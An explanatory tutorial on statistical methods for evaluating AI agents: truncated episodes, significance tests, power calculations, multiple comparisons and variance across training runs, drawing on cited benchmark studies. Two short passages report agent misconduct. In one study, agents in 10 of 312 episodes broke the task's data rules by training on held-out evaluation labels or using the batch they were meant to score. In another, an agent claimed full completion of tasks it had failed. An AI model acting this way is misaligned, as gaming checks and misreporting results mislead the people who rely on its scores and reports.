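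To measure the effect of raising the step limit, Shao and colleagues took episodes that a lower limit had kept to exactly two searches and reran them with a limit of six steps. They combined the reruns with the other results, for a total of 10,000 episodes per model. With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct answers within two searches fell from 61.5% to 52.8%, and the share of episodes with more than two searches rose from 0% to 37.7%. The overall share of correct answers rose by only 1.7 points. Someone who had only the results with the reruns and re-scored them at two searches would have underestimated the model's accuracy under the lower limit by almost nine points. The much larger Qwen3-235B hardly changed, going from 81.0% to 80.9%.

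More steps help when the original limit was too tight. In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 15 steps for each question in a series about scientific papers. Success rose between 5 and 10 steps and then levelled off, and failures due to the limit dropped sharply over the same range. An agent that ran out of steps could still give one final answer, so cutting the 15-step episodes off at step five and re-scoring them wouldn't have reproduced the real five-step result.

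At other times extra steps don't help. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tripled the step budget of a baseline agent on simulated household tasks, and the agent's average success rate went from 8.8% to 8.5%. The agent kept returning to the same places and repeating failed placements. The paper's main results list 10.4% for what appears to be the same baseline, so a 0.3-point difference means little, but there is no sign that the agent was short of steps.

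### How close were the agents that ran out of steps?

The upper end of A's range, 90%, is based on the assumption that every truncated episode would have succeeded if it had continued. Gan and colleagues provide rare evidence on this assumption. They divided each website task into parts a reviewer could check, and used screenshots and the website's state to examine how far the agent had got after each action.

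In the setting with written guidance and a limit of 25 actions, GPT 5.5 failed 102 of 165 tasks, after reviewers corrected for successes that the automatic scorer missed. Forty of these failures used all 25 actions and could be analysed for partial completion. The highest share of a task's parts completed at any point in these runs averaged 56%. Eight runs reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%.

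An agent that has completed 56% of a task may be one click from success or stuck in a loop. Of the 102 failures, 32 were mainly caused by scrolling up and down without finding anything new, which was the most common cause. Only 13 were classified as running out of actions before reaching the needed page or state. Progress also slowed early by the agent's own estimates, with the first action adding 24 percentage points, the second 19, and the sixth only 4. Those estimates are rough, since the agent reported 100% completion in seven of the failed episodes.

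Scores under the two limits are consistent with this. With guidance, the agent solved 61 tasks when limited to 15 actions and 63 when limited to 25; without guidance, it solved 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues caution that the two limits aren't directly comparable. The agent also attempted each task only once per setting, so small changes may be luck. For an agent like this one, the lower end of a range such as 70% to 90% is the better guess. Whether more steps would have rescued a particular episode depends on why that episode failed.

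### Truncation during training

Truncation also matters in training. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They update this estimate toward a target, which is the reward for the latest step plus the estimated value of the next state. After a termination, the next state's value is zero because no more reward can follow. After a truncation, the task could have continued, so the next state's estimated value should normally stay in the target. For example, if a step in A's training earned a reward of −0.01 and the next state had an estimated value of 0.40, the target would be 0.39 after a truncation but −0.01 after a termination. Software that treats truncations as terminations therefore teaches the agent to undervalue the states it was in when time ran out. However, if the time limit is part of the task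 and the agent can see how much time remains, reaching the limit does count as a termination. This error can produce a worse checkpoint, but it doesn't change how to count that checkpoint's truncated episodes in an evaluation.

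## Testing whether one agent beats another

Agent A succeeded in 14 of its 20 episodes and agent B in 9 of its 20, a lead of 25 percentage points. Testing whether luck alone could explain this lead starts with a *null hypothesis*, here that the two agents have the same chance of success. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If the test is sound, researchers who follow this rule will wrongly conclude that one of two equally good agents is better at most 5% of the time.

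A p-value of 0.20 means that two equally good agents would differ by at least this much in about one evaluation in five. It doesn't mean that the agents have a 20% chance of being equally good.

### Two separate groups of episodes

The simplest comparison ignores the matched starting conditions and treats the log as two unrelated groups of 20 episodes. Between them, the agents had 23 successes. If they are equally good and the episodes are independent, every way of dividing the 40 episodes into two groups of 20 is equally likely. *Fisher's exact test* uses this to calculate the probability that k of the 23 successes belong to A:

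P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 23 − k)/C(40, 23).

Adding this up for k from 14 to 20 gives 10%. Counting equally large leads for B doubles that, so p = 0.20.

Fisher's test is conservative. With 23 successes in total, a 15–8 split gives p = 0.054 and a 16–7 split gives p = 0.0095, and no value between them is possible. In this case, a 5% threshold therefore produces a false positive less than 1% of the time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the test's conservatism mainly to such gaps between possible results.

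*Barnard's test* has smaller gaps because it doesn't treat the total of 23 successes as fixed. For every success rate the two agents might share, it calculates the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one, measured in standard errors. The highest of these probabilities is the p-value. For A and B, it is about 0.13, at a shared rate slightly above 60%. According to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, fixing the total can lose up to 26% of the information. The gain from Barnard's test is often modest, though. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* ranks Fisher's test as the least powerful of five and Barnard's as the second least powerful.

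### Using the matched starts

The 20 matched pairs of episodes in the invented log divide as follows.

| | B succeeded | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 8 | 6 |
| A failed | 1 | 5 |

In 13 pairs both agents had the same result. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, such pairs carry no information about which one is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other seven. If the agents are equally good, each of these is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that at least six of seven tosses land the same way is

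p = 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.125.

If all m disagreements favour the same agent, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.0625 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six wins if there are no losses, and each loss increases the number of wins needed.

| Losses | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Smallest lead in 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 points |
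| 1 | 8 | 35 points |
| 2 | 10 | 40 points |
| 3 | 12 | 45 points |

A's lead of 25 points could not have been significant in this test, however the successes had fallen.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied the same reasoning to seven public agent benchmarks. With n tasks, the smallest lead that can be significant is 6/n, or 12.5 points for 48 software repairs. For 33 web tasks it is 18.2 points, but the best and worst of the 32 recorded results were 15.2 points apart, so no pair could differ significantly. They also ordered the agents by cost and looked at each step from one agent to the next more expensive one with a higher score. In 27 of 35 such steps, the gain in accuracy wasn't significant.

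The number of possible wins can be smaller still, because an agent can only win where its rival fails. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) evaluated methods that recheck a language model's answer and replace it when confidence is low. The model's first answers to 60 arithmetic problems included only four errors. Even a method that corrected all four and introduced no new errors would have reached only p = 0.125, so no improvement could have been statistically significant. Sethi recommends counting the rival's failures before running a comparison.

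The exact McNemar test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For A and B it gives p = 0.07. Mid-p gains power by giving up the strict guarantee of at most 5% false positives. For example, it counts five wins without a loss as significant, at p = 0.031, but when two equally good agents differ on five episodes, one of them wins all five 6.25% of the time.

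A paired test is valid only if both episodes in each pair start from the same conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which one agent would have received a modified copy of each code repository and the other the original. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the tasks differed, even though their names matched.

### An interval for the difference

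A p-value says little about how much better A might be. For separate groups, a good interval for the difference can be built from the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit is

25 − √((70.0 − 48.1)² + (65.8 − 45.0)²) = −5 points,

and the corresponding calculation with the other two limits gives an upper limit of 50 points.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. In 2024, Miller recommended that evaluators of language models analyse the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference as

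(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)/n.

The covariance is positive when both agents tend to succeed and fail on the same episodes. Here the numerator is 0.21 + 0.2475 − 2 × 0.085 = 0.2875, and the standard error falls from 15.1 to 12.0 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 32 episodes per agent to reach the same standard error.

The normal approximation then gives 25 ± 23.5, or 1.5 to 48.5 points. That interval excludes zero, although the exact test gave p = 0.125. In simulations of paired comparisons with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contain the true difference too rarely. A simple correction, adding half a pair to each of the four cells in the table above before the calculation, gives −1 to 46 points.

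All these figures treat the pairs as independent, so they apply at most to these four tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, we have only four data points, the differences of 20, 40, 40 and 0 points. Their average has a standard error of 9.6 points. Using the multiplier of 3.18 for four tasks, the interval runs from −5 to 55 points. This is much narrower than the corresponding interval for A's success rate alone, because hard tasks lowered both agents' scores.

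### Overlapping intervals and non-significant results

Requiring two agents' separate 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether their scores differ significantly. Two equally wide intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96 standard errors of a single score. The standard error of the difference is only √2 times as large as that of a single score, so a gap of √2 × 1.96 single-score standard errors is enough for significance. If one agent succeeds in 120 of 200 episodes and another in 100 of 200, their intervals overlap (53% to 67% and 43% to 57%), but the normal approximation gives p = 0.04 for the difference.

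The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant result as a tie. The data on A and B are compatible with no difference and also with a lead of 46 points. To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a difference too small to matter and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Srinivasan and Menzies tried this on the 48 software repairs, using 90% intervals and a margin of ±10 points. About 40% of the pairs of agents didn't differ significantly, but only 4.8% passed this test of equality.

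### How many episodes a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%.

Let Δ be the true difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n unpaired episodes per agent. The observed difference has a standard error of

SE = √(V/n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

A result is significant when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 SE. Observed differences scatter around Δ in a bell curve, and 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.84 SE below its centre. Power is therefore 80% when Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE, and solving for n gives

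n = 2.8² × V/Δ².

For true rates of 45% and 70%, V is 0.4575 and n is 58. A slightly more exact formula, which uses the variance under the null hypothesis for the 1.96 term, gives about 60, and Fisher's test needs about 68 because it is conservative. With 20 episodes per agent, power is only about 36%, so a comparison like the one between A and B would miss a real 25-point difference nearly two times in three.

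With pairs, V is the share of pairs that disagree, minus Δ². If 35% disagree, as in the log, about 40 pairs are enough. A difference of a given size is easier to detect when fewer pairs disagree. For this reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed, because n depends on 1/Δ². On the 48 software repairs, a lead of 12.5 points can just reach significance, but Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that 80% power requires a true gap of 20.7 points. Larger benchmarks can also be too small when scores are close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated how many questions were needed to support each of 40 rankings of one model above another on a public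 leaderboard, and found that 11 of them were based on too few.

Bjarnason and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate how many evaluation passes each agent needs. The formula becomes n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between passes by the same agent. The table shows the number of passes per agent needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 points (median) | σ = 1.8 points (highest) |
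|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that σ, the spread between passes, is known and equal for both agents. With one pass each, an evaluator can't estimate σ and has to take a value from elsewhere. With two passes each, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the smallest entries in the table are too low for anyone who estimates σ from the same data. Even ten passes leave σ uncertain. If an agent's ten passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true σ could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 2.7, and the number of passes needed to detect a 2-point gain between 5 and 30. The table also applies only to the 500 software repairs in the study, not to new tasks.

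A power calculation should use the smallest difference that would change a decision, chosen before the evaluation. Jarmak warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because a small observed difference always implies low power and the calculation adds little to the p-value.

### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 20 unpaired episodes per agent, an observed lead must exceed about 30 percentage points to be significant. Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 50%. The better agent then has a significant lead in about 9% of evaluations, and its average lead in those evaluations is about 38 points, nearly four times the true difference of 10. About one in 20 significant results favours the worse agent.

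If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers see mostly these exaggerated leads. Repeating the evaluation will usually give a smaller difference, even if nobody made a mistake the first time.

Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, at first without a significance test. One configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on one task. Jarmak then ran every task three times with each configuration. The overall lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the lead on that task disappeared. One unusually low score had caused most of the original difference.

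### Several checkpoints, prompts or metrics

The 5% limit on false positives applies to a single comparison. If an evaluator makes k independent comparisons and no real difference exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five comparisons and 64% for 20. Comparisons on the same episodes aren't independent, so the true figures are usually lower, but still above 5%.

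A report that shows only the last comparison can hide the earlier ones. An evaluator might save five checkpoints during training and report the best, try several prompts, or measure success rate, mean reward and step counts and emphasise whichever improved. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 45%, the same as B's observed rate. After 20 episodes each, the best of them would score about 58% on average. Stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 also makes chance differences more likely to look real, unless the evaluator uses a sequential test designed for repeated looks at the data.

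The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For five checkpoints the threshold is 0.01, which requires eight wins without a loss instead of six. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but makes real differences much harder to detect when there are many comparisons. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank/k, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

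Srinivasan and Menzies applied both corrections to all 561 pairs of the 34 recorded results on the software repairs. Without a correction, 36.9% of the pairs did not differ significantly. The figure rose to 40.1% with Benjamini-Hochberg and to 62.6% with Bonferroni. Most of the uncertainty was therefore present before any correction, because 48 tasks are too few to distinguish many of the pairs.

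A correction is possible only if the evaluator reports every attempt. When the number of attempts is unknown, it is cleaner to choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and compare it with B on a new set.

### 584 episodes on one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compares combinations of a scaffold and a language model. The "runs" in the title are repeated episodes of one task, not training runs. In each episode, an agent had to improve the code that trains a program to predict which US flights will depart late. The score was the program's AUC on a million flights that the agent never saw. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.

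The 584 episodes came from three experiments. The first ran six scaffolds on six model services, with about three episodes per combination. The second repeated six combinations (three scaffolds, two models) 52 times each under fixed settings. The third ran the same three scaffolds 52 times each with a larger model.

In the second experiment, the average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between episodes of the same combination was 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated what an evaluator with only three episodes per combination would have concluded. When two scaffolds were compared on the same model, the scaffold with the lower average over all its episodes came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible three-episode draws.

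"Weaker" here means weaker in the full sample. The two closest averages differed by 0.0015, with a standard error of about 0.0023, so even about 50 episodes per scaffold were too few to tell which of the two is really worse.

They estimated the number of episodes needed using n = 16 × σ²/Δ², the formula above for evaluation passes with its constant rounded up to 16.

| Comparison | Observed difference in AUC | Episodes needed on each side |
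|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst scaffold on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst scaffold on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers are for the widest gap on each model, chosen after seeing the results, so they are somewhat too low for a comparison planned in advance. The scaffolds also ranked differently on different models. In the second experiment, one scaffold came last on one model and first on the other.

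The seven highest scores in the second experiment were misleading because the agent's code had broken the task's rules about data. This happened in 10 of the 312 episodes. Five programs trained on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score. Excluding all ten episodes lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the gap between the best and worst average.

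These results come from a single task, and the numbers may differ on others. They changed even on flights from the following year, where the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code and the six averages spanned 0.0021 instead of 0.0095. But the variation between identical episodes was 0.0060, still larger than the spread of the averages.

### When a few episodes are enough

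A small comparison can detect a large difference. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, ten matched episodes give a significant McNemar test about 93% of the time, assuming the two agents' outcomes are independent. In the flight study's second experiment, all 302 episodes that followed the rules improved on the starting code, so a handful would have been enough to show that the agents could improve it. Having only ten episodes is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a result. Small samples are a problem mainly when the claimed difference is modest or was selected from many.

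Choosing a good program also takes fewer attempts than ranking the agents that write it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a policy of making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the program with the best score on the evaluation data. Its median result was 0.0081 better than that of a single attempt, nearly the gain from using the larger model. With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136. On the following year's flights, the gain from three attempts fell to 0.0022.

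This works because a finished program can be scored precisely. The scoring error on a million flights was about a twentieth of the spread between episodes, so the program with the best score was usually the best program. But a checkpoint's success rate over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 10 points, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest rate from several mostly selects for luck.

Choosing one agent can still cost less than ranking them all, if a near-best choice is acceptable. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated *successive halving*, which spends a little on testing every candidate, drops the worse half and repeats with the survivors. At a quarter of the cost of a full evaluation on the software repairs, it found the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, but its choices scored an average of 1.4 points below that agent. The simulation assumed that the cost of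 each attempt was known in advance, which it normally isn't.

Someone who has to choose between A and B now, when both cost the same, doesn't need p < 0.05. The probability that A has the higher success rate is 94%, assuming independent episodes and the uniform priors that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Choosing A is sensible, since a wrong choice between two similar agents would do little harm. A published claim that A is better needs stronger evidence, because other people will build on it.

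## What one training run says about a training method

Agent A did better than agent B, which is the same model before training. That is also evidence about the training method, but it comes from a single run. Another run could produce a better or worse checkpoint than A, and we can't tell from the log how much better or worse.

### Two parts of the variance

Suppose that the checkpoints a method produces have true success rates that scatter around the method's average with a standard deviation of τ (tau). If an evaluator plays n independent episodes with one of them, the variance of its score, as an estimate of the method's average, is

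τ² + p(1 − p)/n.

More episodes shrink only the second part. More training runs shrink both parts, because with R runs and n episodes for each resulting checkpoint, the variance of the average score is this whole expression divided by R.

The table below assumes a τ of 5 points and a success rate of 70%. The last column is for two equally good methods, each trained once. An evaluator compares their scores at the usual 5% threshold, using the number of episodes as the sample size.

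| Episodes per checkpoint | Standard error from episodes alone | Standard error for the method | How often one method looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 11.4 points | 8% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 6.0 points | 29% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 5.1 points | 69% |

The sample size for a claim about a method is the number of training runs, so adding episodes never brings the method's standard error below 5 points. False positives also increase as the evaluation grows, because with 2,000 episodes the test detects small differences between the two checkpoints. Those differences are real, but they come from chance in training and would change with new runs. Reimers and Gurevych found the same thing in practice when they compared a learning approach with itself.

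In a log as small as A's, training luck may add little uncertainty. A's 25-point lead over B has a paired standard error of 12.0 points. If τ were 5 points, the standard error would rise to 13.0 when the lead is used to estimate the method's average gain on these tasks. But the 5 points are an assumption, and A's log contains no information about τ, because estimating a standard deviation from R runs involves dividing by R − 1, which is zero for a single run.

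### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents on games and simulated robots ran into this problem first because they could repeat their training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves, which plot reward against training time, looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave p = 0.0016.

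There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and in a few of them the two groups will look very different by chance. The experiment therefore shows how misleading five runs can be, but not how often that happens. Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that averaged only the best of several seeds.

A second example uses the same robot. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran two algorithms with five seeds each and compared them using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. The test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference in reward ran from 259 to 1,564. Both results count as significant, although Colas and colleagues say the two algorithms perform equally well. They recommend choosing the number of seeds with a power calculation. With a τ of 5 points and negligible evaluation noise, the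 power formula from the previous section gives 16 training runs per method to detect a 5-point gain and 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

Such calculations assume that results follow a bell curve, which they sometimes don't. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm on a task in which a car must climb out of a valley. The average return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a minority near −250, so the average described neither group. In another of their examples, an algorithm occasionally produces a very bad agent. Five runs would include no such agent 77% of the time, and it took about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

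In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean as a way to manage with fewer runs. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for combining results from many environments, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the average. Across runs of one method, it can hide failures such as the moon landers that flew off into space.

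Someone who will train only once needs to know the range of likely outcomes, which a confidence interval for the average doesn't give. Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all the agents a method would produce. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval settles at the actual range of that share of agents instead of shrinking towards a point as a confidence interval does.

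The simplest version runs from the lowest result to the highest. The confidence that it contains at least a share β of all agents is

1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)βⁿ,

where n is the number of training runs. For 90% of agents, the confidence is 3% with three runs and 26% with ten, and it reaches 95% with 46. Three results that lie close together are therefore poor evidence that a fourth will join them.

### Spreads between runs of language-model agents

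Retraining a language model is expensive, so most of the available measurements rest on three runs. Three papers from 2026 report such measurements. *MLToolBench* trains agents to develop machine-learning programs, and compares reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome with SPICE, a method that also rewards individual tool calls. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies which training data produce good coding and terminal agents, and trains its best reinforcement-learning recipe three times. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) trains agents to answer difficult questions by searching, with three seeds for each of six set-ups.

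| Source | What differed between runs | What all runs shared | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | Order of tasks, sampling of attempts | A checkpoint already fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| Raoof and colleagues | Sampling, the step at which training stopped, the learning rate in one run | A checkpoint already fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.8 and 1.0 points, for averages over groups of benchmarks |
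| Liu and colleagues | Training seed | The original language model | 1.0 to 3.0 points |

These spreads are small compared with the robot examples, but the third column gives a reason for caution. In *MLToolBench*, repeating the full method would include collecting new demonstrations from the teacher model and fine-tuning on them again. The three runs repeated neither stage, so they shared any luck in those stages. The starting point clearly matters, since SPICE reached a success rate of 69.2% from the fine-tuned checkpoint and 58.8% from the original model. Liu and colleagues started from the original model, but they made only 21 updates to a small set of added parameters, which limited how much the runs could differ.

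An experiment by Raoof and colleagues hints at how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned a model twice on each of five mixtures of task sources, once with the examples shuffled and once taking the sources in turn. The two versions' average scores differed by less than 0.3 points for three mixtures and by 1.5 and 1.8 points for the other two. If the order has no systematic effect, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs. The differences were enough to change the best-scoring mixture from the one with four sources when shuffled to the one with eight when not.

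A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation depends on the number of runs as follows.

| Training runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

A standard deviation of 1.0 points observed across three runs is therefore compatible with a true value above 6. Pooling several estimates helps if the methods plausibly vary by similar amounts. Liu and colleagues report 18 standard deviations, one for each combination of six set-ups and three benchmarks. Their root mean square is 1.9 points, which is a better guide than the 1.0 to 1.5 points for the paper's own method alone.

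Three runs per method can be enough to detect a fairly large gain. On one benchmark, the full method of Liu and colleagues averaged 49.6% and ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 46.0%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but that result depends on assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs needs at least four runs per method to reach significance, because with three, p is 0.10 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

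### Training luck or evaluation luck?

The reported standard deviations include luck in the evaluation as well as in training, because each checkpoint's score comes from a limited number of episodes. To estimate τ², the evaluation's share has to come off:

τ² ≈ (variance of scores between runs) − (variance of one score due to evaluation).

Raoof and colleagues measured evaluation noise by evaluating one of their checkpoints twice. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks. Scores from the three training runs differed by at most 1.5 points on a set of 500 software repairs, but by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. The researchers conclude that most of the variation on a single benchmark is evaluation noise.

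Their results on the three benchmarks that guided the project are less clear. The evaluation error in the last column is the typical standard error they report for one score.

| Benchmark | Main run | Different stopping step | Different learning rate | Standard deviation between runs | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (100 tasks) | 35.7% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
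| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 16.0% | 19.3% | 15.4% | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 8.6% | 12.4% | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the variance between runs is 5.8, of which evaluation noise accounts for 2.6. The remaining 3.2 corresponds to a standard deviation between training runs (τ) of about 1.8 points, slightly more than the evaluation error. With so few runs, the true τ could be anywhere from 0 to about 5 points, and the changes in stopping step and learning rate may have contributed to the estimate. The data are consistent with either evaluation noise or differences between training runs being the larger source of variation.

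In *MLToolBench*, subtracting the variation expected from evaluation luck leaves none to attribute to training luck. Each checkpoint attempted 25 tasks ten times. If attempts at the same task were as similar as in the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, evaluation luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, more than the 0.6 and 1.0 observed on those tasks. The agents may have been more consistent than assumed, the shared evaluation seeds may have made the scores more alike, or the three runs may have scored similarly by chance. In any case, a small standard deviation between three scores is weak evidence that training luck is small.

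The number of episodes largely determines which kind of luck dominates. At a success rate of 70%, the two parts of the variance are equal when n = 0.21/τ². That is 84 episodes for a τ of 5 points, 525 for 2 points and 2,100 for 1 point. If language-model agents typically vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, most of the variance comes from the episodes in an evaluation with a few dozen of them, and from the training runs in an evaluation with thousands.

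### When one run might be enough

One defence of a single run is that similar experiments have already measured how much results vary between runs. Raoof and colleagues use this defence in comparing eight sources of data for reinforcement learning, with one training run per source. Average scores varied by 7.6 points across the eight sources and by 2.0 points across their three repeated runs, so they conclude that the source matters.

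The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since eight results usually span a wider range than three results do. The repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so eight equally good sources would typically span about 3 points. The best source scored 21.7% and the next 17.4%, and all three runs with the best source beat every other source, so its advantage looks real. The remaining seven sources span only 3.3 points, roughly what luck would produce, so their order is weak evidence of which data are better.

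Liu and colleagues face the same problem when they remove parts of their method to see which ones matter, because they trained each reduced version once. Removing one part lowered the scores on three benchmarks by 2.3, 1.9 and 1.7 points, and removing another lowered them by 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7. They acknowledge that the smaller differences are within seed noise, but point out that every score fell. However, all three scores for a reduced version come from the same checkpoint, so one unlucky training run could lower them all. With three runs of the full method and a standard deviation of 1.0, a single run of a reduced version would have to score 5.0 points below the average for the difference to be significant. With the pooled standard deviation of 1.9, which is better established, it would still have to score more than 4 points below.

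Borrowing a standard deviation works better for A. Even the largest one in these papers, 3.0 points, would raise the standard error of A's lead only from 12.0 to 12.4 points. An evaluator who makes this argument should borrow from a method with a similar starting point and amount of training, and use a value near the top of the plausible range. No borrowed standard deviation accounts for the chance that an occasional run fails completely.

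A very large effect also makes repeated runs less necessary. In *MLToolBench*, the first SPICE run succeeded 69.2% of the time and the first outcome-only run 48.0%. Chance differences between training runs would have had to be enormous to explain that gap, and two further runs of each method gave nearly the same one. One run is also enough to show that a method can produce an agent that solves a task no earlier agent could solve, but not to show how reliably it does so. After one successful run out of one, the 95% lower limit on the share of runs that would succeed is 5%, and after three out of three it is 37%.

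An evaluator can also avoid the problem by making claims only about the released checkpoint. Users of a released model don't care whether another run would have produced a worse one, so τ is irrelevant to them. But papers often use the same score to support a broader claim about the method. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, for instance, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent collect data to train another language model, and changed only the software around the agent. The trained models improved by 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points under three versions of the software. They conclude that the software matters, but with one run per version, the differences could also reflect luck in the data collection or the training.

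The last argument is that a single run already provides a measure of variation. Training software usually saves several checkpoints, and their scores fluctuate. If scores always varied at least as much within a run as between runs, this fluctuation would give an upper limit on τ without more training runs.

There is no reason to expect scores to vary as much among late checkpoints of one run as they do between separate runs. Late checkpoints share almost their entire training history, including its chance events, whereas separate runs share only their starting point. Patterson and colleagues describe agents that got stuck in the same corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. Scores within such a run would hardly vary but would be far from those of a successful run.

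Fluctuation within a run can also greatly exceed the differences between the final results of separate runs. During the main run of Raoof and colleagues, the average training reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and then collapsed to 0.14, yet the benchmark scores of the final checkpoints from their three runs were within about 2 points of each other on average. The comparison is loose because training reward and benchmark scores are different measures. Fluctuation within a run can help identify unstable training, but it is a poor substitute for a second run.

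### Choosing the best seed or checkpoint

Evaluators who train several times may report only the best result. With a τ of 5 points and 20 episodes per checkpoint, the best of five training runs will score about 13 points above the method's average. Only about 2.5 of those points reflect a better checkpoint, and the rest are luck in the evaluation. With 2,000 episodes per checkpoint, the best of five scores about 5.9 points above average, and 5.7 of those points reflect a better checkpoint.

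The second evaluator has found a good checkpoint and can reasonably release it. Testing it on fresh episodes measures how well that checkpoint performs, but the score still overstates what the method achieves, because someone who trains once should expect about an average run, not the best of five. The average score over all five runs is the better measure of the method.

The main run of Raoof and colleagues happened to score highest of the three on the benchmarks in the table above, with an average of 21.7%. The three runs averaged 20.9%. The starting checkpoint scored 15.1%, so reinforcement learning added 5.8 points on average, compared with 6.6 in the main run. All three runs gained at least 4.6 points, which is stronger evidence for the method than the highest score alone.

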